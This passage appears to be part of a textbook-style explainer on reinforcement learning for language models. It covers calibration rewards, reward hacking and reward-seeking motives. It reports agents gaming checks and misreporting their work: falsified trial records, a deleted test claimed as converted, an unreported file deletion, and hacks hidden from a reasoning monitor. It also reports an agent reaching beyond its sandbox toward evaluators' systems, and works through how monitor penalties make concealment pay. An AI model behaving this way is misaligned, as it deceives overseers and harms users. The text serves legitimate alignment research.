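where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \big[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is never positive and is zero only when $q = p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.09 for a stated confidence of 30% and −0.27 for a stated confidence of 90%.

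Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the trainer scored only the confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Some other scoring rules that favour honesty would not work in place of the Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, which has no limit on its penalties, an answer given with an honest confidence of 30% would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the 0 earned by the answer sure to be wrong.

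Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on either mathematics or HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from HotpotQA so that the model would often be unsure. Calibration error below is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers sorted into ten groups by confidence.

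| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other kinds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
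| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

In the correctness-only rows, accuracy and calibration error add up to almost exactly 1, as they would for a model that gave near-certain confidence to every answer. The correctness-only model's calibration error on familiar questions fell only because more of its answers were right. Asking this model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR without that analysis reached 0.09, so the reward accounts for most of RLCR's improvement.

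The mathematical result that honesty does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible policy, not to the path that training takes to get there. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ran RLCR on three models and again found better calibration, but accuracy on mathematics was lower than with ordinary RLVR, by 0.6 points for one Qwen model, 2.0 for another and 7.4 for a Llama model. Their own method has the model rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a mismatch between the two ratings when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This reduced the largest loss to 2.8 points and improved calibration further.

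### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a large set of factual questions. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and reports the share that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining, which the company calls the hallucination rate. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and abstains on about 16 questions, while one with a rate of 4% gives about 2 wrong answers and abstains on about 38.

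Leading models differ by about that much. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Rates can also change quickly within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, tested in September, with no loss of accuracy.

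These figures don't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. The models also differ in their pretraining text, example answers and amount of reasoning during the test, and the figures don't include the rewards used in training. The test also doesn't record how sure each model was, so we can't tell whether a wrong answer was a guess or a confident mistake. The evidence that rewards matter comes from the controlled experiments, in which researchers changed the reward and kept the starting model the same.

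### Why answers become less varied

Training for average reward also discourages a model from varying its answers. Suppose a patient's symptoms leave a 40% chance of tuberculosis, 30% of pneumonia and 30% of bronchitis, and the model earns a reward of 1 for naming the right illness and 0 otherwise. If it names each illness as often as that illness is likely to be true, it will be right 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 34% of the time, compared with 40% if it always says tuberculosis. The average reward is the average of the answers' chances of being right, weighted by how often the model gives each one, so it is highest when the model always gives the most likely answer. A doctor who saw only that answer would not learn that the patient has a 60% chance of having a different illness.

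Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to write several different answers in one response and rewarded it for the number that were correct. When a question has only one right answer, this rewards pass@k directly. A second version also has the model give a confidence for each answer and subtracts the average Brier score from the reward.

One study compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to give three answers with three separate samples from a model trained in the ordinary way. On a set of medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, the score for correct diagnoses rose from 0.62 to 0.79, but the accuracy of the first answer fell from 50% to 42%. The reward ignores the order of the answers, so training did not favor putting the best one first. On short programming tasks, the average number of correct programs out of three rose from 0.98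 to 1.35, the accuracy of the first program rose from 29% to 49%, and the responses used less than half as many tokens. The answers were also much more varied, but this is weaker evidence, because a separate part of the reward required them to differ.

Variety can disappear even among equally correct answers, partly because a model trains on a limited number of attempts. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update changes the model without including a particular rare solution. If the model solves a problem with probability $\mu$, and uses the rare solution with probability $\tau$, the chance of this in a group of $N$ attempts is

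$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that the rare solution doesn't appear. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, since GRPO learns nothing from those. For a model that solves a problem half of the time and uses the rare solution 5% of the time, the formula gives 45% with two attempts, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Eight attempts, a common choice, is the worst of the three, because a group of two often gives GRPO nothing to learn from and a group of 32 usually includes the rare solution. The correct solutions that appear in a group gain probability, and some of it comes from correct solutions that don't appear.

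Their remedy multiplies every advantage in a group by $(1 - X/N)^\gamma$, where $X$ is the number of successes, $N$ is the number of attempts, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. At $\gamma = 1$, a group with seven successes out of eight has an eighth of its usual effect, and a group with two successes has three quarters. Less of the training therefore goes to reinforcing what the model already does well, which slows the loss of rare solutions but does not stop it. With eight attempts per problem, the weighting raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3%. It also improved two variants of GRPO by 3.2 and 3.6 points, and single-attempt accuracy stayed level or improved. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 was about as high as ordinary GRPO achieved with 32 attempts.

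### Equal averages and different worst cases

Suppose an agent can choose between two plans. Plan A always earns 10. Plan B earns 20 in 95% of cases and loses 180 in the other 5%, so it also averages 10. The standard objective is risk-neutral, meaning it ranks plans only by expected reward, so it ranks these two equally. If plan B earned slightly more when it worked, training would favour it.

Risk neutrality can also lead to behaviour that looks reckless when the reward can't fall any further. Arora and colleagues trained a language model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which uncovering a mine ends the game, with a reward only for clearing the board. Its errors became more frequent in the second half of the game. Hitting a mine earned the same reward as running out of turns, so a risky move that might clear the board could be the better choice than a safe one that left it unfinished. With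 GracefulRL and half credit for surviving, the share of games that ended on a mine fell from 17.0% to 6.0%. The share the model won rose from 67.4% to 77.4%, possibly because careful play left boards that were easier to finish.

That experiment changed what each outcome was worth. A risk-sensitive objective keeps the rewards as they are and changes how training combines them. One version subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

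$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R)$$

Plan A's variance is 0 and plan B's is 1,900, so plan A scores higher for any positive $\lambda$. Another version maximises conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome over only the worst cases. Over the worst 10% of cases, plan A averages 10, while plan B averages −80, because half of those cases are losses of 180 and half are gains of 20.

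A cautious objective gives up some average reward. Judged by its worst 10% of cases, plan B is worse than doing nothing, which earns 0, even though plan B earns 10 on average. Rare disasters are also hard to learn from, because most groups of eight attempts at plan B would not include one. Training only on groups without a disaster would make plan B look better than plan A under either objective.

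## What happens when the score misses what was intended?

A reward usually measures something easier to compute than what the designer wants. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a motorboat racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent collecting points would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

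This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's designers intended. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it similarly, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The learning itself worked well, since the agent became better than people at getting points. Its behaviour was a failure only because OpenAI wanted it to finish the race.

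### Where the score comes from

A program check measures whether a result passes certain tests. It takes few resources to run, and flattery has no effect on it, but it misses everything the tests don't cover. A program that mishandles a tenth of all lists of dates has a 53% chance of passing six randomly chosen tests. If the tests never change, one that only stores the six expected outputs passes every time.

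Many tasks have no such check. Nobody can write a program that decides whether a letter of condolence is tactful, but people can read two letters and say which is better. In RLHF, the trainer collects many comparisons of this kind and fits a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

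$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The trainer adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability it gives to the choices people made, then uses its scores as the reward for the language model.

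A score learned from human preferences measures what people like when they read an answer, which may differ from what is true or useful. If readers can't check a claim, a confident mistake may score higher than a hesitant correct answer. Training on this score can also turn a mild preference into a near-certainty. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the gap in scores is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy gives A about 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer B almost never get it.

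An AI judge is a language model that scores answers, often against a written list of criteria. It is much cheaper than human readers and can assess qualities that no program can test, but its score measures only how good the answer looks to that model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems with easy shortcuts and compared an AI judge's verdicts with human review. The judge was highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking.

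Judging is harder during training because the model being trained adapts to the judge. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models learned hacks too subtle for the judge to catch, impersonated the judge, or used their tools to get around it.

Process rewards can come from any of these sources. They measure whether each step looks right, but not whether the steps lead to a correct conclusion. Rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces has the same problem. Suppose each valid step in a proof earns 0.1 and a correct conclusion earns 1. A proof with fifteen valid steps and a wrong conclusion then scores 1.5, while a correct proof in four steps scores 1.4. The trainer can prevent this by rewarding only the change in the estimated chance of success, so that detours add nothing to the total,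 but then the estimate has to be accurate.

### Why no intention to cheat is needed

Michie's matchbox player could have learned to hack its reward. If the operator had consistently mistaken a certain final position for a win, the operator would have added beads for the moves that led there, and the matchboxes would have produced that position more often. This would have happened without any intent by the matchboxes to deceive the operator.

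The same thing happens in the policy gradient. Let $V$ be how well an answer does what the designer intended, and let $\varepsilon = R - V$ be the error in its score. The gradient of the expected reward then splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[V] + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon]$$

The first part improves the model's answers, and the second makes overrated answers more common. The trainer has access only to $R$, so the update can't favour either part.

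Suppose a model writes eight date-sorting programs. One solves the problem, one returns stored copies of the expected outputs, and six fail. The first two both pass, so GRPO gives each an advantage of +1.73. On a harder task, all seven genuine attempts might fail and only the program with stored outputs pass. That shortcut then gets +2.65, and each genuine attempt gets −0.38. An impossible task with a flawed check is worse, because every attempt that passes must exploit the flaw.

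This reasoning applies to any trait that goes with high scores. Suppose each update changes an attempt's probability in proportion to its current probability times its advantage. The share of attempts with a trait then changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[T] = \alpha\,\text{Cov}(T, R)$$

where $T$ is 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for the rest, $\alpha$ is the step size, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when attempts with the trait score above average. If 10% of attempts use a shortcut that always passes and the other 90% pass 40% of the time, the average reward is 0.46 and the covariance is 0.1 × (1 − 0.46) = 0.054. With a step size of 0.1, the shortcut's share rises from 10% to about 10.5% in one update.

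Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a formal framework for measuring such pressures, to find out which ones make misaligned traits more common. The formula above has no term for what the model believed or wanted. It also doesn't imply that every shortcut will spread, since a model may never try one, or may take a long time to do so, as with the exploit in the toy model of competing actions.

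### How often current models take shortcuts

Researchers usually measure this by giving finished models tasks where a shortcut is possible and counting how often the models take it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a route the task should not allow, using an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. AISI did not prompt any model to cheat.

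All five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With that many runs, chance could shift a rate by about three percentage points either way, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models may not be. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating.

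AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in the records of these runs. It had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but the monitor can still miss cases, so the rates are lower bounds. When AISI asked the models about their actions, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Some described the action as allowed, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

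In one case, AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model kept looking for another way to succeed, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) examines a related problem using 40 workplace scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model changed the records of the other 25 and described this as correcting errors. Each scenario has two versions, one in which the agent is told to achieve the result and one in which it is told only how much depends on it. Four AI judges rated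 the runs from 0 to 5, but none rated its own model's runs. A median of 3 or more counted as a deliberate violation.

In the revised 2026 version, violation rates for the 12 models ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and nine of the models were at or above 25%. These are the results for six of them:

| Model | Violations when the prompt only stressed the target | Violations when the prompt demanded the result |
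|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Averaged over all 12 models, demanding the result raised the violation rate only from about 29% to about 33%, so direct orders can't explain most of the violations. Models also often rated their own runs as unethical afterwards. Rates rose from older to newer models in four product families and fell in five, so newer models weren't reliably safer.

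The benchmark can't show whether reinforcement learning caused any of this. Li and colleagues say it supports neither causal claims about training nor estimates of how often such incidents happen in real use. With only 40 scenarios, even Claude Opus 4.7's perfect record is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. The same model cheated in 9.1% of AISI's runs. A rate measured on one test therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

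More recent models vary just as widely. On 1 December 2026, TechCrunch reported on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a comparison by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

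Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 14.1%, more than three times that of Opus 5.5, so rates can also differ a lot between models from the same developer. But the uncertainty is large, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

How often agents cheat depends partly on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before any of them could see a teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The agents' weights never changed during these experiments, so the agents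 were adapting within a task, not learning from new training.

Ordinary use seems to produce fewer severe cases. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert, then reported that it had converted the set. Many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those from evaluations designed to offer one.

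*Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides the most direct evidence about training. It tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools and found hacking rates from 0% to 13.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took shortcuts substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, but part of the difference may be because DeepSeek-V3 had also learned from example answers and R1-Zero had not.

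### A penalty on written reasoning

An obvious response is to have a monitor look for hacks during training and to penalise the ones it finds. But the monitor's verdict then becomes part of the score, and a model can exploit it like any other part. Suppose an undetected hack earns 1 and a detected one earns $-k$, and the monitor detects a fraction $d$ of them. A hack earns $1 - d(1+k)$ on average. If honest attempts succeed with probability $p$, hacking pays better when

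$$d < \frac{1-p}{1+k}$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $k = 1$, the threshold is 20%. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of the hacks that the model discusses in its reasoning but only 10% of those it doesn't mention. On average, a hack the model discusses then earns −0.8, an honest attempt earns 0.6, and a hack it doesn't mention earns 0.8. Training will push the model towards hacking without mentioning it.

A penalty of 5 would lower the unmentioned hack's average to 0.4, which is worse than honest work if the monitor never flags honest attempts. But if it flags 5% of them, their average falls to 0.32 and the unmentioned hack is again the better choice.

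Google observed this kind of change when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The run was small and was not part of training any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that gives the figures.

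Over the run, language about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually go with hacking became 26% more common. Someone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

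In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although it comes from a single pair of small runs. Google uses the result to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, an attempt that hacked without mentioning it lost less reward than one that mentioned it, so the update made silence about hacking more likely, whether or not the model planned to hide anything.

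Hu and colleagues propose using the monitor without penalising the hacks it finds. Their method, GRAFT, confines the training updates from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, which the trainer later removes. This can also prevent hacks that the monitor missed, presumably because similar hacks rely on the same weights. They have tested it only on small models with simple monitors, so it isn't clear whether it would work on a large model with a wide range of hacks.

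### Better checks and mixed scores

Many hacks are possible only because a check was carelessly designed, and developers can fix that. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past incidents, identified eight recurring kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, and turned them into a checklist for designers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that closing off shortcuts in its environments reduced the rate of hacking. Efroni instead deliberately adds detectable shortcuts to coding and computer tasks, so a program can record when an agent takes one. This avoids relying on human inspection or an AI judge, both of which can be unreliable.

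But a designer can only close or plant a shortcut that someone has thought of. Tests hidden from the model would catch a program with stored outputs, but not an agent that deletes another team's file. In Gabor and colleagues' comparison, hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Catching one hack also doesn't always prevent the next. Vaid found that 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat.

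Combining several scores reduces the advantage of a hack. Suppose the reward for a program is the average of its test result, 1 or 0, and a judge's rating of the code. A program that returns stored outputs passes the tests but gets a rating of 0.2, so its reward is 0.6. Honest code gets a rating of 0.8 whether or not it passes, so its reward is 0.9 for a pass and 0.4 for a failure. Honest code therefore gets a higher average reward if it passes more than 40% of the time. With the test result alone, it would have to pass every time to match the stored outputs.

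The mixture doesn't help when the model rarely solves a task honestly, or when it learns to fool the judge too. It works best when each score covers the other's weakness, as the correctness and confidence scores do in Damani and colleagues' calibration reward.

### Limits on optimisation

Trainers can also leave the score unchanged and restrict how much the model changes to raise it. The KL penalty does this by keeping the model close to a reference model. If a hack and an honest solution both get a score of 1, the best policy under the penalty keeps the same ratio between their probabilities as the reference model.

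Suppose that on an easy task the reference model solves the problem honestly 25% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the best policy passes about 98% of the time, and only about one pass in 250 is a hack. This is strong protection, since training without the penalty could end up with either method. Now suppose that on a hard task the reference model solves the problem honestly only 0.01% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time. The best policy then passes about 60% of the time, and 99% of those passes are hacks. The penalty preserves the reference model's ratio of honest solutions to hacks, so it helps most on tasks where that ratio is already high.

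It gives less protection when a hack can score higher than any honest answer, which can happen with a learned reward model. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this by using one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score from the small model kept rising, while the score from the large one rose at first and then fell. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty brought no more real improvement than stopping training early. Stopping early is easy, but the trainer has to know when the true quality starts to fall, which requires a better measure than the one used for training.

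### Approving steps instead of results

With an ordinary process reward, training adds up the rewards for all later steps, so a step can get credit for something that happens long after it. A stricter approach scores each step only on whether an overseer approves of it at the time, which amounts to a discount rate of 0. The overseer can consider a step's likely effects when deciding whether to approve it, but the actual result doesn't change the step's score.

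Suppose a model writes the tests for a date-sorting program and then writes the program. If the reward depends on whether the program passes those tests, the model can learn to write tests that even a faulty program would pass. With step-by-step approval, weak tests get a low score, and passing them later doesn't raise it. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this approach in 2025 with a method called MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning led a model to write undemanding tests for its own code, but training with MONA did not.

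The method removes the incentive to set up a hack over several steps, but a single step can still mislead the overseer. It also gives up some of the main benefit of learning from outcomes. If AlphaGo Zero had needed an overseer's approval for each move, it could hardly have learned a good move that no expert understood. Step approval is therefore most useful where people can recognise a sensible step and an undetected hack would do more harm than a missed discovery.

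### What a hacked score leaves open

A hack shows that the score rewarded something the designer didn't want, but not why the model did it. A model that hard-codes the expected test outputs may have learned a habit that earned rewards in training, may have understood the request as "make these tests pass", or may have considered what the grader could see and chosen accordingly. All three would produce the same program and get the same score.

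Separate experiments can help distinguish between them. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to exploit tasks depended on its beliefs about whether anyone was overseeing it, how capable the grader was and whether it could get partial credit. A crude habit wouldn't respond to those beliefs, so habit can't fully explain that model's behavior. The boat-racing agent exploited its score without any comparable beliefs about a grader.

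## Do models trained with reward come to seek it?

The claim that a trained system maximises reward can mean that reward changes the policy, that the policy behaves as if it were maximising reward, or that the policy represents reward in some way and acts to get more of it.

Training with reward guarantees only that reward changes the policy, because the trainer computes each update from the reward. Whether the policy behaves as if it maximised reward depends on how well the training worked and on the situations in which we test it. A model that never tries a shortcut is never rewarded for it, and a policy that earns full reward in training may earn little in a new setting. A policy can also improve without representing reward. Michie's matchbox player got better at noughts and crosses, but nothing in it stood for winning or for the operator's verdict.

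Reward-seeking, in which a model chooses actions because it believes the grader will reward them, requires that further step. A reward-seeking model would write honest code as long as it believed that honest code scored best, and would stop if that belief changed.

### The argument that reward is not the target

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not generally what a trained agent tries to get. He reasoned that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not be aimed at getting reward. Turner was writing mainly about policy gradient methods, the family that now includes GRPO.

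Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens what the robot was computing at the time, such as recognising a can and reaching for it. Later the robot works out that pressing the button causes these changes. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened any computation about the button. If the robot has come to care about tidying, it might also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of tidying, and leave the button alone for that reason.

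Turner argues that training selects for everything that goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. This answers the usual reply that training selects policies that get a lot of reward, so it should end up with policies that want reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals whose main aim is to do so.

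Q-learning has been proven to find the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. Similarly, a person can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never trying it, however rewarding it would be.

Turner restated the argument in December 2025, after widespread reward hacking led people to ask whether it had failed. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended solution, such as storing the expected test outputs, from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Nearly all observed hacks are unintended solutions. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence about tampering, but much weaker evidence about whether models choose ordinary actions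 because they expect a reward. Turner accepts that nobody knew how to test that reliably.

Turner also withdrew part of the original argument, which assumed that an agent early in training has no concept of reward and so no thoughts about reward to strengthen. Language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems obsessed with it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. A counterexample would be a model that, more than 70% of the time across varied settings, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task, and that also tried to influence the signal itself, without instructions or demonstrations to do so.

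### What a capable model can know

*When is reward ever the optimization target* records the essayist Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that plans with a model of its environment can predict which actions lead to reward and choose them. A language model trained on text written by people who plan may have learned to do the same, even if the algorithm that later adjusts its weights involves no planning.

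Such a model can also learn about its own training. It may have read how developers score code, it can open a test file, and it can notice that a task resembles a benchmark. It can use this knowledge to work out what the grader checks and supply it, which works for programs, essays and search questions, whereas storing expected outputs works only when the tests are fixed. Broad training might therefore strengthen reasoning about graders more than it strengthens any single trick. This objection shows how reward-seeking could arise, but not that it will. Broad training also strengthens the ability to do the tasks properly, and a model that does them properly may not need to think about the grader.

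The line between tampering and unintended solutions is also less clear than Turner's restatement suggests. Suppose a model has to speed up a function and instead makes the timer report zero. The timer is an input to the reward, so this could count as either one.

### The agent that ran right

Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a clear case of training that produced a different goal from the one it rewarded. They trained an agent on a video game by rewarding it for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions this case alongside a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray rather than signs of the disease.

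This is goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. It differs from reward hacking, in which the reward is given for the wrong thing, as in OpenAI's boat-racing game. The coin game rewarded exactly what its designers wanted, but running right and collecting the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so the updates did not favour either.

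If one level in a hundred had put the coin elsewhere, an agent that always ran right would have averaged a reward of 0.99, and one that always collected the coin would have averaged 1.00. Training could have acted on that difference, but only slowly, and only if some attempts happened to reach the misplaced coin.

The coin agent wasn't seeking reward either, because an agent that represented the reward and acted to get it would have turned back for the coin.

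### Two motives with the same training record

Geodesic extended its toy model of competing actions to competing motives. The policy has a probability $p(z)$ of acting on each motive $z$, and each motive has its own probabilities for the available actions $a$:

$$\pi(a) = \sum_z p(z)\,\pi(a \mid z)$$

The reward depends only on the action, so two motives that lead to success equally often in training have the same advantage, even if they would lead to different actions elsewhere.

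Suppose an ineffective motive completes 10% of tasks everywhere. A helpful motive completes 90% everywhere, and a score-focused motive completes 90% in training but only 10% in new situations, where it doesn't expect a score. Training starts with the ineffective motive at 80%, and the other two share the remaining 20% in a ratio of 3 to 2. With very small steps, the policy gradient gives these results by the time the ineffective motive has fallen to 1%:

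| | Helpful motive starts ahead | Score-focused motive starts ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful motive, start | 12% | 8% |
| Score-focused motive, start | 8% | 12% |
| Helpful motive, end | 89% | 10% |
| Score-focused motive, end | 10% | 89% |
| Success in training, end | 89% | 89% |
| Success in new situations, end | 81% | 18% |

The two runs have identical training curves, so a developer who looked only at rewards couldn't tell them apart. A different motive came to dominate in each run because the starting models differed slightly.

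Geodesic also suggests a reason for optimism. A model might occasionally misbehave in training when acting on a scheming motive, and so succeed slightly less often than when acting on a faithful one. Training could then strengthen the faithful motive, even if it had little influence at first. But this argument assumes that the motives are separate, which may not be true of real models.

### Which motives could training favour?

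In December 2025, Alex Mallen of the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to compare an AI's possible motives. It starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it. So for any motive, we can ask how strongly training would reinforce an AI that acted on it.

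For a coding agent, the chain of causes might run from the code, to passed tests and a high rating from a reward model, to the reward, to influence over how the finished model behaves, and finally to whatever that model brings about in the world. Mallen identifies three families of motive that could earn the highest possible reward:

- Fitness-seekers want that influence over the finished model, or something that closely causes it, such as the reward.
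- Schemers want something further down the chain, such as long-term power. They seek reward because it gets them into use with their goals intact.
- Mixtures of simpler drives, which Mallen calls kludges, might combine a drive to pass the visible tests with a drive to please the reward model, without any overall aim.

All three could write the same code in training. Once deployed, a schemer would look for chances to gain power, while a fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever it expected training to reinforce. A mixture might behave much as it did in training or do something nobody predicted.

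The model doesn't determine which family training is more likely to produce. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking fitness and scheming are both simple, because one aim covers every task. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether reward still serves its real goal. Training never uses that check, so the schemer may lose it and become a fitness-seeker. However, there are vastly more possible long-term goals than ways of seeking reward, which Mallen counts in favour of scheming. That is weak evidence without some reason to think networks are likely to learn those goals.

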